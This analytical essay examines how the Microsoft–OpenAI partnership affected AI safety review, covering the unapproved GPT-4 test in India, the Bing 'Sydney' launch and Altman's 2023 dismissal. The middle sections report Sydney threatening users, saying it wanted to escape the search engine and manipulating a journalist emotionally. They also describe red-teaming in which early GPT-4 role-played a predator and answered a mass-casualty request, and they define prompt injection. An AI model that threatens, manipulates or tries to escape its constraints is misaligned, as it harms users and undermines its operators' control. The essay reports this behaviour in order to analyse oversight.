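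A DSB review of GPT-4 might have caught the problem behind the rude replies, but nobody has shown that the user who complained in November was talking to GPT-4. Sydney had run on older models for about two years, and Microsoft may have been testing several at once. GPT-4 is more likely because the replies resembled those of February, when the chatbot did run on it. If the user was talking to an older model, the fault lay in Microsoft's chatbot, and a review of GPT-4 would not necessarily have revealed it.

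The people in the test were ordinary users who, as far as anyone has reported, had not agreed to try an experimental model. From their point of view, Microsoft had released it, though Microsoft might have argued that a small test was not a release and so the DSB's rules did not apply.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, was one of Musk's witnesses at the trial in May 2026, Piedmont Exedra reports. She testified that the model in India posed little danger, but that the precedent mattered. Her concession about the danger makes her more credible, since it did not help Musk's case. Her point about precedent is also sound, because reviewing a fairly harmless model gives the reviewers practice for a dangerous one and lets each company find out whether the other will keep its word. After what happened in India, OpenAI had reason to doubt that Microsoft would wait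 for approval when it was in a hurry.

### What OpenAI's leaders did about it

Tasha McCauley, one of the nonprofit's directors, learned of the test by accident. According to Farrow and Marantz, an employee approached her as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about it. Windows Central gives the same account without naming the director, and adds that Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test.

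Both accounts imply that Altman already knew. He probably did, since the news had reached ordinary employees, but he may have considered a small test in one country too minor to raise at a board meeting. Still, Microsoft had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model on the public without the agreed review, and the directors could not respond to the breach because they didn't know about it.

Microsoft was responsible for skipping the review, and OpenAI's management was responsible for leaving its directors uninformed. The outside directors were also uninformed about ChatGPT's launch, in which Microsoft had no evident role, so the partnership is hard to blame for Altman not telling them about India.

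Kokotajlo also faulted the DSB, which he said learned about the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the chatbot out more widely. It is unclear which reports he meant. If they were the complaints from India, the DSB had time to object before the February launch. If they were the ones that made headlines after the launch, it could still have asked Microsoft to fix the problem before admitting more users. Microsoft limited the length of conversations in February, but no published account attributes that to the DSB.

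### OpenAI's warning

Microsoft's search team received GPT-4 in September 2022 and had about five months to turn an unfamiliar model into a public product.

OpenAI put competitive pressure on Microsoft during those months, although Microsoft had already been in a hurry in October. Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses* summarizes a June 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice that it would start testing ChatGPT in public. Microsoft was just beginning to build OpenAI's models into Bing, and its executives were anxious because a free chatbot from their own supplier could make theirs look late.

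According to the same article, OpenAI's team warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot too early on an unreleased version of GPT-4. The team advised Microsoft to move slowly because reducing the number of inaccurate and strange answers might take time, but Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway.

The story came out four months after the launch, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in letting people know that it had advised against launching. But the story is plausible, because OpenAI followed its own advice and did not release the same model until March. The warning was also specific enough to be useful, since users did get strange answers.

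Altman did not repeat the warning in public, and he helped promote the new Bing at its launch. Anyone watching would have concluded that OpenAI approved. He may have thought Microsoft had dealt with his team's concerns, or decided that a public disagreement would do more harm than a flawed chatbot.

OpenAI may also have given formal approval. If the DSB's predecessor cleared the GPT-4 product of early 2023, as Shaw said, then OpenAI's representatives on the panel presumably agreed to a release that OpenAI's own staff had warned against. The people who gave the warning may not have been on the panel. Another possibility is that the panel did its job, but its remit was too narrow. It reviewed models for dangerous abilities, while Sydney's problem was how a particular chatbot behaved in conversation, which the companies' procedure left to Microsoft's own review.

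### What users found in February

Microsoft first opened the new Bing to a limited number of people from a waiting list. They found serious problems in less than a week.

Fortune (2023) describes an exchange in which a user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet. It gave the release date as 16 December 2022 and the current date as 12 February 2023, but treated the February date as the earlier one. It then insisted that the year was 2022. In the screenshots, it also suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and complained that the user had not been good.

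Other conversations were more hostile. A writer for Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot about its bad press and about people who had used "prompt injection", a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its instructions. It replied that two people in particular had harmed it, that it was willing to harm its enemies, and that it would like to sue several publications for slander and libel. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, the chatbot wrote that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, that it loved him, and that his marriage was unhappy. Roose wrote that the conversation left him "deeply unsettled", and the Times put it on its front page.

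The chatbot could not act on its threats, because it could only search the web and write text. Its false answers were probably the bigger practical problem, since people tend to trust search engines. But it also insulted users and argued with them about what year it was, so it was clearly not ready for release.

The way the system worked is part of the explanation. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes what the language model received each time a user sent a message: the message itself, the recent conversation, the top search results, and a "metaprompt" containing Microsoft's instructions about tone and behaviour. The model then produced text that continued from this input. In a short conversation, Microsoft's instructions made up a large part of the input, but as the conversation went on, earlier messages made up more and more of it. If those messages were emotional or hostile, the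 most likely continuation was also emotional or hostile.

The search results may have made matters worse. After journalists wrote about Sydney's outbursts, the system would retrieve their articles and give them to the model whenever a user asked about the incidents. This would explain how a chatbot with no lasting memory of other people's conversations could generate text about wanting to sue specific publications.

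### The repairs

Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply. The chatbot now politely declined to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft soon started raising the limit, and it planned a control that would let users choose between more precise and more creative answers, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*.

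Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's search and AI work, wrote that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". The company also said that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never encounter it. That description fit Roose, who was deliberately exploring the chatbot's limits, but not the person who wanted to see *Avatar*.

The five-turn limit worked quickly because it crudely cut conversations off before they could go wrong, but it also removed much of the point of having a chatbot. Warren writes that Microsoft needed months of further work before people could have long conversations again without an outburst, and that in June the chatbot still often got things wrong. OpenAI's reported warning that the problem would take time to fix was therefore accurate.

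### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft began extensive testing of GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, trying to provoke harmful answers from the model without any safeguards. Microsoft's responsible AI staff were among the first people at the company to get the model. When one tester asked the model to play a sexual predator grooming a child, it did so alarmingly well, and Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards.

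Microsoft then adapted the model for its own use. Hundreds of workers repeatedly chose the better of two answers, and the company trained the model on their choices. It also had copies of GPT-4 talk to one another, with instructions to provoke objectionable responses, and adjusted its safeguards whenever one succeeded.

Microsoft describes a related method for measuring how often the new Bing produced harmful content. Its experts wrote templates for conversations that might go badly, and a program simulated a user by following them. GPT-4 then labelled the resulting conversations, using guidelines that the company refined until the model's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers. This let Microsoft check far more conversations than people could read.

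The launch was also cautious in some respects. Users had to join a waiting list and sign in with a Microsoft account, which made it easier to act against abuse. Filters screened questions and answers, and answers based on web pages included links so people could check them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that much of this work was unprecedented.

Like Nadella, other Microsoft executives argued that private testing had limits. Kevin Scott told Roose that his conversation with the chatbot had revealed things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran the company's consumer marketing, told Axios that nobody could build the perfect product in a lab, according to NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

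The argument has some force. Scott and Bird had tried this approach with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which often showed empty supermarket shelves when asked for pictures about Covid-19. Some employees feared these pictures would cause alarm, and others thought the worry was silly. Scott and Bird released the tool to a limited group, watched how people reacted, and concluded that no change was necessary. Public testing is a reasonable way to settle a question like that if the possible harm is small and the company can reverse its decision.

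But the India test undermines Scott's defence of the Bing launch. Members of the public had already found the problem outside the lab in November, as his theory predicts, and had reported it to Microsoft. Public testing only works as a safety measure if somebody reads the reports and has the authority to delay the next stage. In its April paper, Microsoft wrote that it had learned about the effects of very long conversations "during the preview period", which started in February.

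Microsoft also had reason to look for this kind of failure. In 2016 it released Tay, a chatbot that posted racist and sexist messages on Twitter, and took it down within 24 hours. Scott called Tay a catalyzing event that had made Microsoft work on avoiding similar mistakes. The company seems to have learned from Tay in one respect, since it tested the new Bing thoroughly for hateful and criminal content. But it either missed the chatbot's threats, sulking and declarations of love in testing, or found them and did not postpone the launch.

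Microsoft could have released the chatbot with a five-turn limit and raised the limit as the evidence improved. It could have kept the same release date and waiting list, and the release would have been just as much a public experiment. But a demonstration limited to five questions would have been less impressive, and Microsoft was trying to convince people to switch from Google.

### GPT-4 in OpenAI's hands

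When OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name in March 2023, it said it had spent six months making the model safer and had asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to look for weaknesses. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to comply with requests for forbidden content. The release did not cause a scandal like the one over Sydney.

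Sherwood News interviewed several outside testers who had worked on OpenAI's models over the years, including Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4. Most thought the company took safety seriously and found its process robust. They had seen the work firsthand, although testers chosen by a company may be inclined to think well of it.

The contrast with Microsoft is real but smaller than it looks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work, only a little longer than the five months Microsoft's search team had with the model, and Microsoft took part in some of the same testing. Microsoft also had a harder task, because it was connecting the model to live search results. And OpenAI could be patient with GPT-4 because it already had ChatGPT, from which it was learning how people behave with a chatbot.

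Still, OpenAI held back its best model for five weeks after Microsoft had put it on the market, which a company that cared only about being first would have found difficult. If Microsoft's hurry had been pushing OpenAI to move faster, the effect would likely have shown then, but OpenAI seems to have kept to its plan of an early 2023 release.

### Dividing the responsibility

Microsoft deserves most of the blame for the chatbot. It built the product, overlooked the complaints from India, rejected OpenAI's advice and chose the launch date. OpenAI's leaders could have objected more loudly, but they had no evident power to stop another company from launching its own search engine.

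Microsoft and OpenAI share the blame for the failed safety check more evenly. Microsoft broke the agreement by testing GPT-4 on the public without the DSB's approval. OpenAI then let the breach pass, which taught Microsoft that it could skip the review without consequences. No published account describes Altman or anyone else demanding an explanation, insisting on a fresh review before the February launch, or asking for stricter rules afterwards.

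OpenAI may have let the breach pass because it seemed minor. Campbell, who cared a great deal about safety, did not think the model was very dangerous, and Altman's record suggests that he worried less about procedure than she did. He had also just launched ChatGPT without telling the outside directors, which made it hard for him to criticize Microsoft over approvals.

OpenAI may also have stayed quiet because it depended on Microsoft. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in late 2022, while the companies were negotiating its $10 billion investment, and it announced the investment about two weeks before launching the new Bing. OpenAI was short of computing power and had no other cloud supplier. A formal complaint about the DSB in December or January would have meant accusing Microsoft of bad faith just before Microsoft signed the deal. This explanation remains a guess, because nobody has published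 a message in which Altman or a colleague gives it. But dependence on an investor would be expected to weaken a safety check in this way, even if the investor asked for nothing.

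## Whom do former board members and safety staff blame?

Most former board members and safety staff blame Altman. The directors who dismissed him in November 2023 said they could no longer believe what he told them, and senior colleagues made similar complaints. The safety researchers who left in 2024 objected more to OpenAI's priorities, because they thought its leaders cared more about products than about safety work. Hardly any of these critics blamed Microsoft, although two blamed the profit motive in general.

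### Helen Toner and the GPT-4 approvals

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, joined the nonprofit board in 2021. At a meeting in December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release, Altman told the board that three additions to the model had been cleared. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes the additions as "somewhat controversial". Toner discovered that the DSB had approved only one of them.

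She had found that Altman's statement didn't match what the DSB had decided, but this doesn't explain why he was wrong. He may have lied, or he may have confused additions the DSB was still considering with ones it had approved. It is also unclear whether the DSB had rejected the other two or hadn't yet decided. Either way, a director who believed him had no reason to ask about those two again. No published account shows that OpenAI released them without approval, so the known damage was to the board's oversight rather than to users.

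Microsoft had helped set up the DSB, the panel whose approval Altman misreported, and its representatives there had presumably not approved the two additions either. In the India test, by contrast, Microsoft itself skipped the DSB. Altman had a reason to keep OpenAI's board happy that month because he was negotiating Microsoft's $10 billion investment, but nobody has linked his statement to those talks.

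In 2022, the panel's approval may have been weak evidence that a model was safe. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Developers try things to see what happens, so they have no clear-cut way to test for safety. She thought the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

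In the 2024 podcast that Hetzner reports, Toner said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She said he had an innocent-sounding explanation each time. The directors therefore judged him on the pattern rather than on any one incident. That is reasonable, but outsiders find the judgment hard to check because they know only some of the incidents.

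Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that Altman's dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, Fortune (2023) reported. By then she had a personal quarrel with Altman. In October she had co-written a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. The paper praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have prompted elsewhere. According to Toner, Altman was enraged and lied to other directors to get her off the board, when they were already discussing whether to dismiss him. In March 2024 Altman apologized for how he had treated a director he believed was harming OpenAI, but did not admit to lying.

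In the paper's account of the race, OpenAI's launch made other companies hurry. Toner broadened her explanation in May 2024, when she and Tasha McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This doesn't contradict what she said in December, since directors who dismiss a chief executive out of distrust can also think that money made the company harder to govern. But "profit incentives" could refer to Microsoft's returns or to OpenAI employees' shares, which had become extremely valuable.

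### Tasha McCauley and the uninformed board

McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, joined the board in November 2018, eight months before Microsoft invested, and stayed until Altman returned five years later. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she was "cautiously optimistic" at first because OpenAI seemed devoted to its mission and was "structured to resist pressure from investors". But that structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

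She said the directors became concerned that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior colleagues were complaining about him. They also heard that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She increasingly doubted that the board was meaningfully overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

McCauley knew first-hand what Altman told the board and what he left out, including the India test. Her evidence about the company's culture was second-hand, since directors did not work there every day. She does not say in any of the reported testimony that Microsoft caused Altman's behaviour.

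The directors themselves may deserve some of the blame. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz describes meeting one of them in late 2022, after he had spent two months testing GPT-4 for OpenAI. He thought only half of the roughly 30 outside testers were engaged, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. An early version of the model complied with almost any request, however harmful. OpenAI then supplied a version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but the model did not refuse when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible. When he asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for releasing the model, the staff would not say.

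Labenz took his worries to an OpenAI board member, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. The board member was confident that they could get access if they asked. Labenz had been using it as a customer for more than two months. OpenAI removed him from the testing for talking to outsiders and told the board member not to trust him. The board member then ended the conversation.

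Labenz blames both sides, and he seems to be right. The director could have learned a lot about GPT-4 in one afternoon, without relying on Altman. But when a well-informed outsider reached the board, OpenAI's staff discredited him. Labenz supported GPT-4's release and later praised OpenAI for trying out its safety controls on a weaker model first, with ChatGPT, so he was not hostile to the company. His account of the board does not involve Microsoft.

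### Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati

Toner testified that the dismissal began when Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, approached her with serious concerns about Altman. Sutskever said at trial that he had been thinking about them for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government. In an October 2025 deposition, he described a 52-page memo he had sent to the outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other.

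Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, then chief technology officer, so her account and Sutskever's support each other less than if they had gathered evidence separately. Sutskever changed his mind within days of the dismissal and signed the staff's petition for Altman's return. His complaint was about Altman's honesty. He probably didn't object to speed itself, since he had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year.

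Murati had seen more firsthand. She testified that she was concerned about Altman saying "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her main example was a safety review.

In 2023, as OpenAI prepared GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer later asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No", techyes (2026) reports.

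She inferred her answer from what Kwon told her. Lawyers often give qualified advice, and Altman could have heard a clearer yes than Kwon had given. But Altman had said the legal department made a decision, and the head of that department did not confirm it. An innocent misunderstanding is therefore possible but not very likely.

Reports of the trial differ on whether GPT-4 Turbo got its review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released it without one. But Molo was asking David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, for opinions on assumed facts, so the exchange does not establish whether the model was reviewed. AI Directory, a minor website, reports that Murati said she made sure the model went through the panel anyway. Her version is easier to believe, because someone who had questioned the exemption is unlikely to have ignored what she found.

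If Murati did send the model to the panel, the review went ahead because one executive was suspicious. Schizer told the jury that a board should not tolerate a chief executive who skips a review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. His point also applies to a failed attempt to skip a review, since the next executive might not call the lawyer.

OpenAI may have been working to its own deadline. It announced GPT-4 Turbo as a "preview" at a developer conference on 6 November 2023. Two weeks later, Labenz pointed out that OpenAI had previously released models without warning, when they were ready. He wondered whether Altman had cut the review short to have something to show at the conference, but admitted he was speculating. Neither his theory nor Murati's reported testimony involves a request from Microsoft, which would have taken part in the review that Altman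 wanted to avoid.

Murati also said in her deposition that OpenAI had developed the GPT models with no sense that it would be able to sell them. According to Particle's *OpenAI Trial*, she testified that Microsoft had 6 to 12 months in which it alone could commercialize OpenAI's technology. This exclusivity cannot have stopped OpenAI from selling its own models, because OpenAI put GPT-4 on the market five weeks after Bing did. It may have applied to Microsoft's competitors. If each new model started a new exclusive period, Microsoft would have had a reason to want new models often.

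She gave the most direct evidence of pressure from Microsoft when she described the $100 million revenue target, although she had heard about it from Altman. Yet she called her criticism of him "completely management related". She said that after his return he made decisions too slowly or avoided controversial ones, which seems inconsistent with the claim that he rushed everything.

### Jan Leike and the missing computing power

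In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI far more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Labenz counted the pledge among his reasons for trusting OpenAI.

Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on 17 May that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Hetzner writes that it had become clear to Leike that management did not intend to give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team after Sutskever, Leike and others left.

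Leike knew better than almost anyone how much computing power the team had received, because he was one of the people responsible for using it. He was less well placed to know why it got so little. OpenAI could have said that it still had three years to keep its promise to the team, but once it closed the team, it could no longer do so.

The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI acquired more computing power, because it applied only to what the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's supply doubled in the following year, the promised 20 percent would have been only 10 percent of the new total.

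Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Brockman posted a longer answer on 18 May. He wrote that OpenAI would accept release delays if it needed more time to meet its safety standard, but he did not explain what had happened to the 20 percent.

Leike blamed OpenAI's leaders, but funding dependence explains his complaint better than it explains the others, because OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft and never had enough. Using processors to run ChatGPT brought in subscriptions and helped justify the next investment, while any revenue from Leike's experiments was years away, if it came at all. No one has reported that Microsoft had any say in how OpenAI divided its processors, but OpenAI had a financial reason to favor ChatGPT even without Microsoft's involvement.

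### Rosie Campbell and the closed teams

Rosie Campbell's team at OpenAI, AGI Readiness, considered how to prepare for AGI and was particularly concerned that a few companies might end up controlling most of the world's AI capability. She testified that during her years at OpenAI, the company became less interested in research and more in commercial products. At the end of 2024, she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team.

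Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell heard at the same time about the closure of the superalignment team, but OpenAI had disbanded that team in May. She or the reporter probably conflated the two events. According to a trial report reposted by Sarkari Forms, OpenAI let members of her team look for other jobs in the company, but about half left. Campbell saw no opening where she could continue her work, and said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without "that kind of work being done".

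When OpenAI closed the superalignment team, it said it was spreading the work across its research groups. A safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it than one in a separate team, but someone whose main job is to finish the next model has little time to think about the one after that. A separate team also has a leader who can ask for computing power and complain when the team doesn't get it, as Leike did.

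Campbell was also worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI has since partly addressed this concern. In September 2026, almost two years after Campbell left, it appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had helped invent one of the main methods for training language models, then left OpenAI to study whether AI might threaten its creators. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), he joined the board's safety committee, which has the final say on new models. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was withholding a model over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

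She told the jury that she signed the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return only because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. But she did not say that Microsoft had turned OpenAI toward products.

### The WilmerHale review and the witnesses' motives

After Altman returned, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal, and published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. When Toner made her accusations on the podcast that May, Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, cited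 these findings in reply.

The review matches what Toner said in December 2023, so the dismissal is poor evidence that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast. But the review explains why the directors acted, not whether they had been told the truth about safety. The summary does not mention the GPT-4 approvals or the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. And a board may dismiss a chief executive it distrusts even if nothing forces it to.

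Critics object that WilmerHale left no written report, so the public has only OpenAI's short summary. Robertson and colleagues paraphrase Shivon Zilis, a director until early 2023, as testifying that this concerned her "more than anything else" because she thought the firm had not told the public what really happened. A company that expects lawsuits has an ordinary reason not to put such findings in writing, but its summary will then persuade few people who did not already support it.

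These former insiders have interests too. Leike joined Anthropic 11 days after his post about "shiny products." Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley have no competing company, but they voted to fire Altman, who was reinstated within days, and would naturally like people to think the firing was justified.

Some of their evidence goes against those interests, which makes it more believable. Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive even though she thought he was sometimes deceptive. Campbell testified for Musk but told the jury that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

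The people who kept quiet may not have been satisfied either. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his so he could speak freely. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. But the threat alone probably silenced many people.

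### Could dependence still lie behind it?

Robertson and colleagues report that Microsoft's lawyers asked one witness after another whether Microsoft had been present at the events they described. A list of the main incidents shows that the lawyers had good reason to keep asking.

| Incident | Whom the critics blame | Microsoft's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue target, 2022 | Microsoft, by Altman's account | Said to have tied investment to it |
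| ChatGPT launched without telling the outside directors, November 2022 | Altman | None |
| GPT-4 tested in India, late 2022 | Microsoft for the test, Altman for his silence | Ran the test |
| DSB approvals misreported, December 2022 | Altman | Shared the panel |
| GPT-4 Turbo's review, 2023 | Altman | Shared the panel |
| Superalignment's computing power, 2023–24 | OpenAI's leaders | Supplied OpenAI's computing |
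| Safety teams closed, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | None |

Zilis is the main exception to this pattern. She once assured Musk by text that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but she testified that the events after Altman's dismissal changed her view of the partnership. She is not a neutral witness, since she now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

Few of the others were in a position to know whether dependence on Microsoft's funding influenced Altman's decisions. The outside directors relied on what Altman told them and didn't know what he discussed with Nadella. Leike knew that his team was short of processors, but not necessarily who had received them instead.

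Dependence on Microsoft explains OpenAI's priorities much better than it explains Altman's lack of candour. A company short of money and processors tends to favour work that brings in more of both, whoever runs it. But Altman's colleagues accused him of setting executives against one another and of lying to remove a critic from the board, and neither would have helped him please an investor. The motive for his alleged conduct over safety reviews is less clear. Faster approvals could have helped OpenAI sell more, which would have benefited Microsoft, but he could equally have found the procedures tiresome.

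The two explanations can work together. By McCauley's account, the board was supposed to protect OpenAI from its investors, which it could do only if it knew what the company was doing. When Altman kept the directors uninformed, he weakened that protection, whether or not he meant to. Microsoft's commercial interests could then influence OpenAI's decisions without the board noticing.

On cross-examination, a lawyer asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous computing power, of the kind Microsoft supplied. She agreed that OpenAI needed it for commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, OpenAI could have avoided depending on Microsoft by building smaller models and selling less, but its founders had rejected that idea two years before Microsoft invested.

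## Did Microsoft remove a check on OpenAI in November 2023?

Microsoft could not overrule OpenAI's nonprofit board when the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. But over the following weekend, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. The offer made the dismissal much harder for the board to sustain, and the board took him back within five days. The board kept its legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but using that power had become far more difficult.

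### Why the board had this power

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire the chief executive. Shareholders who want faster sales can replace directors who resist. OpenAI's investors could not do this, because the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that the board could also dismiss Altman without asking Microsoft. Microsoft had approval rights over matters such as mergers, but nobody has suggested that these rights covered the choice of chief executive.

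According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the founders chose a nonprofit because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence. Once investors arrived, the directors' power to dismiss the chief executive for neglecting the mission protected that choice, because it gave a chief executive who depended on an investor a reason to hold back.

The directors' control had a weakness, however, because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, models and computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to the models, and the staff could resign at any time.

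### From the late warning to the job offer

On the evening of 16 November, the board told Murati that it would dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. GeekWire reports that she called Nadella and Scott the next day, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Toner testified that the board had taken no input from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

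Nadella thought a director should have contacted him first, because Microsoft was OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*). An earlier call might have reassured him, but he might also have warned Altman. The board was using a power that was supposed to be independent of investors, and up to this point it had used that power independently.

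Microsoft executives reportedly discussed three options that Friday. They could support Murati and press the board to explain or reverse its decision. If that failed, they could use Microsoft's leverage, including money it had promised OpenAI but not yet paid, to bring Altman back and replace directors. Or they could hire Altman and his best colleagues and rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. No published message shows Microsoft threatening to withhold the unpaid money.

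Microsoft moved quickly to prepare the third option. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded Altman a message from Brad Smith about a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., named after "responsible artificial intelligence". The lawyers had finished the papers and could file them when the state office opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

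On Sunday, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft estimated that it would cost about $25 billion to take in OpenAI's staff, match their pay and replace the shares they would give up. That was an average of about $32 million for each of 770 employees, and the total was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019.

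Nadella said in his deposition that the offer was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been the staff joining competitors. At trial he added that Altman's group had begun talking about starting a new company, which worried him. He wanted to "hang on to the band", whether at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

These reasons are believable because they are openly commercial. Luciano-Adams reports that Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup" at OpenAI, but the messages show that Microsoft was taken by surprise and was trying to protect its investment. They contain no mention of launch dates or safety reviews.

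### How the offer changed the board's choices

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, they could expect to lose some staff and to appoint a chief executive they trusted more. After Nadella's offer, they risked losing almost everyone to Microsoft, which had no nonprofit board and owed its duty to shareholders. The same people could have continued much the same research there, leaving OpenAI's directors in control of a company with few employees.

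Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how to pursue the mission. She said Microsoft's involvement made the employees' threats to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. She had voted for the dismissal and might prefer to blame its failure on a powerful outsider, but her reasoning is sound. Employees who wanted to start a new company would have had to find money, computing power and a model to work on, all of which Microsoft could provide.

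In a podcast interview during the crisis, Nadella said Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". He explained in court that "below" meant computing power, "around" meant the API, and "above" meant products such as Copilot. He had been reassuring customers that these would survive if OpenAI collapsed. He also testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but did not control the company, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). That describes the contract fairly, but those rights were also why Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was so dangerous to the board, since another employer would have got the staff without the models.

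The directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic or making Dario Amodei its chief executive. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A merger with a safety-minded rival would have resembled the one described in the merge-and-assist clause, but Microsoft could have blocked it under its 2019 approval rights. OpenAI would also have had much less to bring to a merger if its staff had left for Microsoft.

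Of the options the board is known to have discussed, a merger with Anthropic seems the most likely to have slowed OpenAI's launches, since Anthropic had held back its own chatbot in 2022. But nothing suggests a merger was close, and Amodei would have taken over a company whose staff wanted Altman.

The offer also influenced people who did not want to work for Microsoft. Rosie Campbell signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return because she trusted Microsoft even less on safety. She believed it was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate", according to the trial report *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She was choosing what she saw as the less bad outcome for safety, and it is impossible to say how many other signatories did the same.

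### The employees' own reasons

By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed the letter, and the total reached 738 of 770, according to Kelly's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*. The signers threatened to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman returned.

The revolt had started before Microsoft made its offer. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, resigned on Friday. Scott told colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign too. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

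Many employees also stood to make millions of dollars from an upcoming sale of some of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. After the board dismissed Altman, Thrive suspended the purchase and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned. This was a more direct use of money to reverse the board's decision than anything Microsoft is known to have done.

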